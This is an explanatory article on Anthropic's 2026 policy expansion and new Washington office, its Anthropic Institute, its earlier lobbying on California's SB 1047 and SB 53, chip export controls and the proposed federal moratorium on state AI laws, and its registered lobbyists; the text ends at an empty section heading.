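# Anthropic's public policy expansion and Washington, DC office (2026)

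## What Anthropic announced in March 2026

On 11 March 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, said it would enlarge its Public Policy team and open its first office in Washington, DC. The team argues for the company's positions before governments. In the same announcement, Anthropic launched the Anthropic Institute, an internal research body that studies how powerful AI affects jobs, security and society.

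Anthropic was then about five years old. It is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the directors of such a corporation may balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. The purpose in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), is to build and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's "long-term benefit". This gives the directors latitude but does not oblige them to fund a particular line of research or take a particular position in Washington.

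Anthropic based both its research and policy plans on a forecast of "far more dramatic progress" in AI within two years. It said that society would soon have to deal with changes to work, new threats, and the possibility that AI systems will begin to improve themselves. On the same day, Sarah Heck, its new head of public policy, told reporters that "the window to get policy right is closing."

### The Anthropic Institute

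Anthropic described the Institute's goal as telling the world what the company learns while it builds frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The case for doing this inside the company is that a developer can see how its customers use a model, and what an unreleased model can do, long before an outside researcher can. Anthropic promised to report on this "candidly". It also called the Institute "a two-way street", saying it would talk to workers and industries facing displacement and let their concerns influence its research.

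Most of the Institute was not new. It brought together three research teams that Anthropic already had, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) gives an example of what each had been doing:

- The Frontier Red Team stress-tests models to find the limits of their abilities. It had used Claude to search the code of the Firefox web browser for security flaws, then tested whether the model could work out by itself how to exploit them.
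- Societal Impacts studies how people use AI in practice. A month earlier it had published a study of when and why workers let AI agents carry out tasks without supervision.
- Economic Research tracks the effects of AI on jobs and the wider economy. It produces the Anthropic Economic Index, a report with data on which business activities customers automate with Claude.

Anthropic said the Institute was also forecasting AI progress and studying how powerful AI will interact with the legal system, and that it was hiring a small analytical staff to draw the research together and publicise it. Hayden Field's article in The Verge, *Anthropic is launching a new think tank amid Pentagon blacklist fight*, put the Institute's starting staff at about 30.

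Anthropic made three founding hires. Matt Botvinick, a resident fellow at Yale Law School and formerly a senior director of research at Google DeepMind, was to lead work on AI and the rule of law. Anton Korinek, an economist on leave from the University of Virginia, joined to study how AI could change the nature of economic activity. Zoë Hitzig had studied the social and economic effects of AI at OpenAI. Field reported that she left after OpenAI decided to put advertisements in ChatGPT. At Anthropic, she was to connect the company's economic research to model training and development.

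Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had run public policy for more than five years, became the Institute's leader with the new title of Head of Public Benefit. He told Field that he had been considering such a move since November, mainly because of the pace of AI progress. He also said that when he looked back over 2025, he found that he had spent more time on policy than on AI research and development. He gave the example of SB 53, a California law that requires frontier model developers to disclose how they manage risk. Clark said he expected the Institute's staff to double every year for the foreseeable future.

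Field and The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* called the Institute an internal think tank, while SiliconANGLE called it a "business unit". The second label is less flattering, but it makes clearer that the Institute's researchers work for the company whose products they study, under one of its founders. They also depend on the company for computing power. Clark told Field that, outside the training of new frontier models, Anthropic divides its computing power week by week according to "what seems most important", with no fixed share for the Institute. He described the company's safety work as a source of profit rather than a cost, saying, "People tend to buy trust." This doesn't make the findings wrong, and some of the data could come from nowhere else, but a legislator who reads them is reading a company's research about its own business.

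### The Public Policy team

Heck succeeded Clark as Head of Public Policy, moving up from Head of External Affairs. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence*, she was to report to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and another of its co-founders. (In August 2026 Anthropic added a chief global affairs officer, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whose duties include relations with the US government, as reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*.)

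Heck has worked in diplomacy and with business founders. She was once country director in Paraguay for the youth exchange charity Amigos de las Américas, whose biography of her, *Sarah Heck*, lists time at the consultancy Kissinger McLarty Associates and several State Department posts. Her subjects at the department included public diplomacy (a government's communication with foreign publics) and countering violent extremism. She then became director for global engagement on the National Security Council, where she led policy on global entrepreneurship under President Obama. The payments company Stripe hired her in January 2017 to run external affairs for Atlas, its service for foreign entrepreneurs who want to do business in the United States, as Yeung reported in *Obama's Former Entrepreneurship Advisor Joins Payments Firm Stripe*. She later became Stripe's head of entrepreneurship.

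Anthropic named five areas in which the team already had "defined priorities and perspectives". It introduced the list with "including", so the list may be incomplete, and it did not attach a bill, rule or target to any area.

*Model safety and transparency* concerns how developers must test their models and what they must tell the public about the results. *Energy ratepayer protections* are meant to keep households and businesses from paying, through their electricity bills, for the power plants and grid connections that AI data centres need. *Infrastructure investments* covers building those data centres and their power supply. *Democratic leadership in AI* is the vaguest of the five. Anthropic did not define it, but it seems to mean that democracies, led by the United States, should stay ahead of authoritarian states in the technology.

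The remaining item, *export controls*, is a settled legal term for government limits on sending goods or technology abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these limits for the advanced chips that train and run AI models. It requires exporters to obtain licences for certain products, and it keeps an "Entity List" of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive them. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) traces how the government has tightened the limits on China since 2018, with new controls in 2022 on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia and AMD responded by designing chips that fell just below the thresholds. In August 2025 the bureau approved one such chip from each company for sale to China, on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds.

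Critics of the controls argue that selling chips to China would strengthen American firms and keep Chinese firms dependent on American chips, whereas a ban encourages China to build its own. Supporters answer that sales would fill gaps in China's supply and give away an American advantage. Anthropic supports the controls. It competes with Chinese developers who want those chips, so it has a commercial interest in the controls as well as a security argument for them.

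A company spokesperson told Axios to expect continued advocacy of a "clear" federal framework for regulating AI, a demand that did not appear in Anthropic's own text. In American politics, that phrase raises the question of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. Preemption is based on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) sets out its forms. It is express when a federal statute explicitly overrides state law, and implied when the override follows from the statute's structure and purpose. Courts find implied preemption when federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room, as in nuclear safety, or when state law conflicts with federal law, either because nobody can obey both or because the state law obstructs Congress's purpose.

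Congress could pass an AI law that voids state rules on frontier models, which would immediately invalidate California's SB 53. If the law instead set a federal minimum and expressly let states go further, SB 53 would probably survive. If it did not address preemption, the courts would have to decide. People who favour broad preemption want one set of national rules, written by agencies with concentrated expertise. Their opponents value the states as places to experiment and as governments closer to the voters. A company with either view could ask for a "clear" federal framework, so readers cannot tell from that word what Anthropic would accept in exchange for one.

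Anthropic said that it was opening "our first office in DC this spring" and "quickly expanding our global policy footprint", but it did not name any cities abroad. It already had employees in Washington. Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* (2025) reported in September 2025 that they had outgrown a coworking space and that the company planned an official office for 2026. Anthropic made the March announcement only days after it sued the federal government over the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk, a finding that restricts the use of its products in defence work. The lawsuit influenced coverage of the announcement, but Anthropic had planned the office at least six months earlier.

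### Research, policy work and lobbying

Anthropic's announcement presented researchers and advocates together, and some of the advocates are also registered lobbyists. The law treats research, advocacy and lobbying differently.

In everyday speech, lobbying is any attempt to influence officials on somebody's behalf, but the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act defines it more narrowly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) defines a lobbying contact as a spoken, written or electronic communication to a "covered official", on behalf of a client, about one of the subjects the act lists, such as legislation. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president and vice president, White House staff, senior political appointees in the agencies, and generals and admirals. A company that employs its own lobbyists counts as its own client.

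Under the act, "lobbying activities" include lobbying contacts as well as planning, research and other background work intended, at the time it is done, for use in contacts. An employee becomes a lobbyist by making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20 percent of their working time for the client on lobbying activities over any three-month period. The guidance gives the example of an employee who spends a quarter of her time on a legislative issue and contacts her company's local congressman once, in June. Nobody has to register at that point. When she follows up with him in August, on her supervisor's instructions, she meets the definition of a lobbyist and the company must register.

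A policy team can therefore do a lot of work that is not legally lobbying. It can draft proposals for publication, speak at think tanks, or meet state legislators and foreign ministers, who are not covered officials. Registered lobbyists are the team members whose federal contacts and hours meet the threshold for registration. Axios reported that Anthropic's federal affairs staff included registered lobbyists from both parties. The policy operation is larger than a count of registered lobbyists would suggest, but counting all policy staff as lobbyists would overstate the amount of federal lobbying.

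Research is harder to classify because its status depends on its purpose. Suppose an economist at the Institute publishes figures on how businesses use Claude, and a colleague in Public Policy later quotes them in a memo to a senator's office about a pending bill. The memo is a lobbying contact, but the economist's work remains research. If the economist had compiled the same figures for the memo, that work would have been lobbying activity. An outsider cannot tell the two cases apart from the figures alone.

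### What the announcement left out

Anthropic did not disclose the Public Policy team's headcount, the budget for the team or the Institute, or the Washington office's address. It said only that the office would open "this spring". Axios wrote that the policy team was tripling, and Field wrote that, according to Anthropic, it had already tripled in 2025, but neither gave the team's starting size.

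Anthropic left a more consequential gap in how the Institute and the policy team relate. It published no rule on whether policy staff may see research before it is published, whether they may ask for changes or delay, or whether the Institute's researchers may join meetings with officials. It also did not say who decides when the two disagree. It said only that what the Institute learns would inform "how our company as a whole chooses to act". Anthropic (2026) was equally general in the research agenda it released in May, where it wrote that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes".

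Field asked Clark what would happen if the Institute's results made the company look bad. Clark replied that the co-founders have "similar values" on public disclosure, and that he and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had agreed the week before on the importance of transparency even when it causes public relations problems. He also pointed to Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. The co-founders' values and Clark's agreement with Amodei would not bind future leaders. The corporate status has legal force, but it only allows directors to accept the harm from publishing an embarrassing finding and does not require them to publish it.

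## Anthropic's policy work before the expansion

Anthropic had dealt with governments for years before it announced its Washington office. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, and one of them, Jack Clark, ran its policy work until Heck took over in March 2026. In *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*, Lee (2025) describes Clark as a British former technology journalist.

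In July 2023 Dario Amodei testified in the Senate that AI systems would probably soon be capable of catastrophic harm, as Anthropic (2024) recalled in a letter. That September the company adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it tests each new generation of models for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards when a model crosses a set threshold. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies including Anthropic promised to publish policies of this kind. Much of what Anthropic later asked legislators for was a law requiring every large developer to publish such a policy.

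Anthropic began lobbying in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, though the federal client record for its lobbying is dated 19 March 2024. Both dates could be right, because the newspaper also reports payments to outside firms since 2023, which may have started before Anthropic registered its own staff. The company's first in-house lobbyist was Rachel Appleton, a former Democratic counsel on the Senate Judiciary Committee. By 2025 Anthropic was spending $3.1 million a year on lobbying, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

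### California's SB 1047

In 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, proposed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from AI. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have to write a safety and security protocol, with enough testing to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, which the bill defined as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They would also have to consider guidance from a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. The state could sue for large penalties before any harm occurred.

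On 23 July 2024, Anthropic told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written, but would if the legislature adopted all the amendments Anthropic proposed. It agreed that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks, but objected that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first product launch under it still revealed many ambiguities. The company argued that a state agency that had never built frontier models would probably do worse, and that its mistakes would have the force of law.

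Anthropic proposed replacing most enforcement before harm occurs with deterrence. Each developer would write and publish its own protocol, and the state would not dictate its contents. The state could act before harm occurred if a company failed to publish or follow its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a catastrophe occurred, the quality of the protocol would help determine whether the developer had taken reasonable care, and therefore whether it shared liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic justified this liability by arguing that a developer can train a model to refuse to help plan a terrorist attack, while a laptop manufacturer has no realistic way to stop a terrorist from planning one on its product.

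This scheme is weak against very large harms, because liability deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Some of the attacks Anthropic described, such as those with biological weapons, could cost far more than that. Penalties before harm occurs are one way to address this, but Anthropic argued that badly designed rules might not reduce the risk at all.

Anthropic also made many smaller requests. It wanted the deadline for reporting safety incidents extended from 72 hours to 15 days. It asked to remove whistleblower rules for contractors and a section on uniform prices for computing. It also asked to remove a requirement that cloud companies identify large customers, which it said duplicated federal rules.

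The legislature adopted many of the amendments. It eliminated the Frontier Model Division and narrowed enforcement before harm occurs, but gave another state agency the power to set binding requirements for private auditors. In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August, signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill." It wrote that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but that it was not certain. It was still concerned about the auditing rules and the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurs. Anthropic did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

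Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) objected that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting. Anthropic's amendments addressed neither objection. The company had counted the cost threshold in the bill's favour, since it spared smaller developers. A year later Amodei told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that Anthropic had had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047.

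### Advice on the federal AI plan and the chip rules

In early 2025, the Trump administration invited comments on what became its AI Action Plan. Anthropic (2025) replied to the White House science office on 6 March, warning that "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, could emerge by late 2026 or 2027.

Its first recommendation was that the government learn to test AI models itself. Anthropic asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department and to have the federal standards agency write national security tests with developers. It reported that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic wrote that developers "should be required" to test for such risks if evidence showed that the risks were critical. In the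 meantime, it wanted the government to build the capacity to gather that evidence.

Other recommendations served Anthropic's business more directly. The company wanted federal agencies to find every task in which employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to it. It also estimated that training a single frontier model would draw about five gigawatts of power by 2027, and proposed a national target of 50 additional gigawatts for AI by that year. To reach it, the company suggested faster permits, new transmission lines and power plants on federal land. The energy section of its 2025 submission did not cover who would pay for the added supply, which is the subject of the ratepayer protections that Anthropic listed among its priorities in March 2026.

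The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Anthropic welcomed the sections on infrastructure, federal adoption and safety testing, and said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own. The company still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards for developers.

The export proposals were the most specific part of the March submission. Anthropic asked the government to restrict the H20, an Nvidia chip for the Chinese market that fell below the export-control threshold. The H20 is weaker than Nvidia's top chips for the initial training of a model, but it is good at generating text. Developers need that ability for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. The administration restricted the H20 in April but had reversed that decision by August.

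Anthropic also defended a much broader measure, the "diffusion rule", which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 to take effect on 15 May. The rule divided countries into three tiers. Close allies faced few restrictions on buying advanced chips, adversaries such as China faced strict ones, and most other countries faced caps on their purchases. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it "strongly supports" the rule and urged the government to strengthen it.

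Anthropic based its argument for export limits on scaling laws, the observation that models tend to improve as developers increase their size, training data and computing power. If computing power determines who leads, and China cannot make enough good chips, then limiting sales should slow Chinese developers. Anthropic compared Nvidia's GB200 with Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, and found that the American chip did twice as much computation per watt. It expected the gap to widen, because advanced chips had doubled in power about every two years while the export limits would stay fixed. By 2027, it wrote, training on older chips could cost ten times as much. With power doubling every two years, a tenfold gap takes six to seven years to develop, so the estimate fits a country that still relies on chips from about 2020.

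DeepSeek was Anthropic's main example, and the evidence from it is mixed. DeepSeek's founder had called the chip embargo the company's primary constraint, and estimated that Chinese developers might need up to four times as much computing power to match American results. Yet DeepSeek had produced a competitive model, R1, which Anthropic attributed to the company's having acquired 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the controls applied to them. This stockpile is a reason to expect the controls to have a stronger effect as those chips age, but it also makes R1 poor evidence of what the controls had achieved so far.

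In a summary for the public, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), Anthropic asked for three changes to the rule:

- Countries in the middle tier with secure data centres should be able to obtain more chips, through agreements between governments to prevent smuggling.
- The government should lower the threshold below which buyers in those countries needed no licence. The rule set it at the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, about $40 million worth, and a smuggler could place repeated orders just under the limit.
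- The Bureau of Industry and Security should get more money for enforcement.

Anthropic cited cases of processors hidden in prosthetic baby bumps and packed with live lobsters to show how inventive smugglers could be. Nvidia publicly attacked Anthropic's position, and TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My! Read NVIDIA’s Criticism of Anthropic* called the dispute a "war of words". Nvidia makes money from selling chips abroad, so it had a stake in the debate, as did Anthropic.

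The Trump administration abandoned the diffusion rule in May, before it took effect. According to the law firm Steptoe, officials promised "much simpler" guidance in its place. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reported that factions within the administration disagreed about what should follow, and recommended keeping some form of country tiers. Also in May, the administration agreed to let the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia import hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. Anthropic kept its position despite losing the argument over the rule. In December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, a former Biden official on Anthropic's staff, testified to senators about the competition with China. Chhabra (2025) pointed out that Xi Jinping had admitted to a shortage of "key core technologies".

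### The attempt to bar state AI laws

In the spring of 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to President Trump's tax and spending bill. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would create chaos and slow innovation. The Senate changed the provision so that states would have to stop enforcing their AI laws to get their share of a $42 billion broadband programme.

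Anthropic lobbied members of Congress against the AI moratorium in Trump's tax bill, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in Albergotti's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (30 May 2025). This set the company apart from its largest competitors. The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025), and the Washington Examiner lists OpenAI and Google among its supporters.

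Amodei argued against the moratorium in The New York Times on 5 June. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him as calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He accepted its premise that inconsistent state laws could be burdensome, but objected that Congress would be removing the states' rules without passing any of its own, during a decade in which AI could change the world. He proposed a national transparency standard that would require developers to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, and to disclose what they did about the risks they found. States could pass similar, narrow laws in the meantime, which the national standard could later supersede.

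Anthropic was willing to give up state laws in exchange for a federal one, so its offer was more limited than a defence of states' rights. In June 2025 it said the federal law should at least cover transparency. It did not say whether Congress should override only state transparency laws or a wider range of state AI regulation, which matters a great deal to states with rules on deepfakes or automated hiring.

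On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, adopting an amendment from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Blackburn had agreed on a weaker version with the moratorium's author, Ted Cruz, but then abandoned the agreement and moved to strip out the provision, Axios (2025) reported.

Anthropic probably deserves little credit for that result. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release from the amendment's Democratic co-sponsor, Maria Cantwell, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, as well as groups from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. The Washington Examiner attributes Anthropic's "legislative victories" partly to the company's expensive lobbyists. But Albergotti had written a month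 before the vote that the provision faced major obstacles and that Anthropic's lobbying probably wouldn't make much difference, and the breadth of the opposition supports his view. There is clearer evidence that the campaign hurt Anthropic. Albergotti reported that it had angered White House staff who worked on AI, who also resented the company's hiring of former Biden officials.

### Transparency rules in Europe and California

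The European Commission published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models on 10 July 2025. The code is voluntary and gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has chapters on documentation, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most capable models. Under that chapter, developers write a framework for managing severe risks, assess their models against it and report serious incidents. Meta refused to sign the code, but Anthropic announced on 21 July that it intended to, saying that the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability.

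After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts to recommend a new approach for California, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to fit their advice. Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, the first large AI company to do so. It said that SB 53 relied on disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had plagued SB 1047 (Anthropic, 2025). The bill would require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, before releasing a powerful new model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They would also have to give the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they used only internally.

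SB 53 closely resembles what Anthropic had asked for during the fight over SB 1047, except on liability.

| Subject | Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 53 in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | The company writes and publishes it; the state does not prescribe its contents | The company writes and publishes it, and explains how it uses recognised standards |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, not 72 hours | Within 15 days |
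| Whistleblowers | No cover for contractors; limited to breaches of the plan and false statements | No cover for contractors; includes substantial dangers to the public |
| New regulator | None | None; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Liability after a catastrophe | The quality of the plan helps to determine whether the developer is liable | No provision |

Anthropic had called liability the core of its 2024 proposal. SB 53 lacks it and depends on publicity and fines. Late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. Anthropic's revenue that autumn was running at about $7 billion a year, so the maximum fine equaled a little over an hour of revenue.

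Anthropic acknowledged that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many competitors already followed. It argued that the law was still worth having because competition could tempt developers to cut back on voluntary safety and disclosure measures. It also asked California to require more detail about tests in future and to give regulators powers to update the rules. It warned that the bill's threshold, 10^26 computing operations used in training, might miss some powerful models.

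Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) contains a statement of support from three members of his expert group, including Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic made its chief global affairs officer eleven months later. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that in December Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

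### The advisory council and the September week in Washington

On 27 August 2025 Anthropic formed a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council of eleven former senators and officials. Its members came from both parties and had held senior posts in defence, intelligence, energy and justice, or advised congressional leaders on national security, according to Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*.

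Anthropic asked the council to help it find and develop uses of AI for the United States and its allies in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and scientific research. ExecutiveBiz's *Anthropic Launches National Security & Public Sector Advisory Council* adds that the members were to help expand partnerships with government and support industry standards for national security applications. Most of this is closer to business development than to advocacy. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* interpreted the council as an attempt to secure a place in a lucrative market. In July, the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and the company was offering Claude to federal agencies for $1.

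In September Clark told Axios that Anthropic would double its staff in Washington and replace its outgrown coworking space with an official office in 2026. The employees there would work on product, policy, and trust and safety. Anthropic was about to begin a week of events in the city, during which Clark and Amodei planned to visit members of the House and Senate, including party leaders and committee heads.

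They wanted to warn the politicians about the speed of change. Anthropic's annualized revenue was then $5 billion, which Clark called "small potatoes compared to where it'll be in a year." He wanted members to expect AI products to grow to a far larger scale and affect their constituents' lives more. He called this the hardest idea to communicate because it had almost no precedent. He also predicted that AI would be a huge issue in the 2026 midterms and the 2028 presidential election, with many questions about the labour market.

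Anthropic asked Congress for a federal law that would make AI companies disclose their safety and risk assessment practices. It had endorsed SB 53, a state bill, days earlier. Clark said that Anthropic would prefer a federal law, but that in a "short timeline world" it had to take the opportunities it could find. He meant that very powerful AI might arrive within a few years, before Congress had acted. Anthropic had given Newsom the same reason in its August 2024 letter on SB 1047.

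Clark described the plan for the office in September, when the Pentagon was a new and important customer, so the dispute that became public in early 2026 cannot explain the decision to open it. The dispute may have affected how many people Anthropic hired or what it asked them to do. The March announcement went further than the September plan in one respect. Clark had spoken of doubling the whole Washington staff, while Axios later reported that the policy team was tripling.

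Anthropic's relations with the administration were already poor. eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* cites a report that the company had refused requests from contractors working with the FBI and the Secret Service, because it bars the use of its models for domestic surveillance. Then in October David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, responded to an essay by Clark about the dangers of AI by accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a company or industry shapes rules to serve its own interests. Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy".

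Part of the accusation is plausible, because SB 53 requires competitors to adopt practices that Anthropic already follows, which gives it a commercial advantage. But Sacks's claim that the frenzy was damaging startups does not fit SB 53 well. Amodei replied on 21 October that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. Anthropic was also not the main force behind the bill. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, and Anthropic endorsed it in the last week the legislature could pass it, according to KQED.

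Amodei's statement also listed the administration policies that Anthropic supported, and cited the advisory council as proof that the company worked with both parties. In December he went to Washington to meet Trump officials and a bipartisan group of senators, and the agenda included export controls. Semafor described the trip as an effort to repair relations. Two months later Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that favours AI regulation.

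## Staff, leadership and the Washington office

Sarah Heck succeeded co-founder Jack Clark as head of Anthropic's policy work when he moved to the Anthropic Institute in March 2026. Heck is not a co-founder, but she reports to one, company president Daniela Amodei.

Anthropic's founders had done much of the most visible advocacy themselves. According to Axios, the company wanted a larger team and a permanent office to engage policymakers and think tanks over the long term, which executives on short visits can't easily do.

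### A chief global affairs officer

On 4 August 2026 Anthropic hired a second senior executive for government relations. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar became the company's first chief global affairs officer, Dastin (2026) reported for Reuters in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. He manages its relations with the US government and the many countries where it is expanding.

Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court and was a special assistant in President Obama's White House. Until July he led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank, where he co-chaired a task force on US national security and nuclear proliferation. That experience is relevant because some AI industry leaders see nuclear arms control as a model for managing AI risks.

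Cuéllar's hardest task was probably finding common ground with the Trump administration. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic's products earlier in the year, and the administration had then used export controls to temporarily stop the company from selling its best models to foreigners. A company spokesperson presented Cuéllar as a consensus builder. Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, told Dastin that Cuéllar would be "open-minded" about the administration's positions. Cass is a friend of Cuéllar's and not an independent judge, but the two have convened bipartisan lunch discussions for years, so Cuéllar evidently has some contacts on the right.

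Before taking the job, Cuéllar had served since January on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of four people that exists to hold the company to its public benefit mission. He resigned from the trust to become an executive under Daniela Amodei, so he does not oversee the managers he works for. Still, a trustee leaving after seven months for a senior job at the company makes the trust look less independent, however he conducted himself while serving on it.

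Cuéllar's duties overlap with Heck's. Anthropic had put Heck in charge of a team meant to "help inform and shape AI governance around the world", and five months later it gave Cuéllar responsibility for relations with governments at home and abroad. When Anthropic announced their appointments, it said that each would report to Daniela Amodei. A chief officer usually outranks the head of a team, so Heck may now report to Cuéllar, but the public accounts of his appointment do not make this clear. If she does not, officials have two senior contacts at Anthropic, and it is unclear which one decides what the company will accept in a negotiation.

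Cuéllar, the executive responsible for Anthropic's relations with the US government, works from the San Francisco headquarters rather than the Washington office, which the company opened to improve those relations.

### The size of the policy team

In March 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic's policy team was tripling, and Field reported that it had already tripled in 2025. These reports are hard to reconcile, although both reporters got their information from Anthropic.

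Both statements could be true. A team of ten at the start of 2025 would have grown to 30 by the end of that year, and a second tripling would bring it to 90. Anthropic may instead have given both reporters the same figure, which one described as growth already achieved and the other as growth still under way. In that case the team of ten would have grown only to 30. The reporters may also have been counting different groups, since Axios was writing about the company's presence in Washington and Field about the whole policy team.

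Legis1, a service that covers Congress and lobbying, counted four in-house lobbyists in Anthropic's filing for the third quarter of 2025. There were seven in both the first and second quarters of 2026. A ninefold increase in the team would probably have produced a larger rise, but Anthropic could have hired many analysts and foreign staff without registering them as lobbyists.

Both reports are consistent with the team having at least tripled between the start of 2025 and the completion of the expansion. Even this depends on Anthropic's own count, and it does not establish the team's actual size.

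### The registered lobbyists

Lobbyists are the only policy staff Anthropic must name publicly. In its federal lobbying report for January to March 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed seven, three of them for the first time: Anthony Cimino, Benjamin Merkel and Justin Maturo. The second-quarter *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists the same seven. Neither report lists Rachel Appleton, the company's first in-house lobbyist.

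The reports list earlier government posts only for the three new lobbyists. Lobbyists with blank entries may still have worked in government. Mary Croghan's entry is blank, but the Washington Examiner describes her as a former senior Republican aide on the House Judiciary Committee who also held posts in the White House and other House offices.

In the second quarter, all seven lobbyists worked on three broad subjects, listed on the form as computer industry, science and technology, and defence. Smaller groups of them worked on four other subjects.

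| Lobbyist | Earlier government work | Party of employers | Other subjects, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthony Cimino (new) | House Financial Services Committee, 2007–2012 | Not stated | Health, consumer protection, energy, labour |
| Justin Maturo (new) | Several House members' offices; Defense Department, 2024–2025 | Democratic | Energy, labour |
| Benjamin Merkel (new) | Senator Patty Murray's office, 2012–2024; White House, 2024–2025 | Democratic | Labour |
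| Mary Croghan | House Judiciary Committee; other House offices; White House | Republican | None |
| Leah Graham | Not stated | Not stated | Health, consumer protection, labour |
| Jared Powell | Not stated | Not stated | Health, energy, labour |
| Brian Peters | Not stated | Not stated | None |

Cimino is the only one who worked on all seven subjects. He also signed both reports, and the federal register lists him as Anthropic's contact, so he probably manages the lobbyists' day-to-day work.

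Merkel spent twelve years with Murray, a Democrat from Washington state, and rose from staff assistant to legislative director. He then handled Senate relations for the Biden White House. Maturo has worked in the House for most of the time since 2011. He was deputy chief of staff to Mark Takano and later to Derek Tran, both California Democrats, and between those jobs he spent eight months as a special assistant at the Defense Department. He left Tran's office in January 2026 and was lobbying for Anthropic before the end of March, when the company was in open conflict with the Defense Department.

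Merkel's case also shows that someone can work on policy at Anthropic for months before appearing in a lobbying report. In May 2025, USAfrica's *Anthropic's independent AI strategy clashes with Trump era policy shift* (2025) called him a legislative analyst at the company, at least seven months before Anthropic first listed him as a lobbyist. Tarun Chhabra, the former Biden official who testified to senators for the company in December 2025, is not listed as a lobbyist.

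### Is the team bipartisan?

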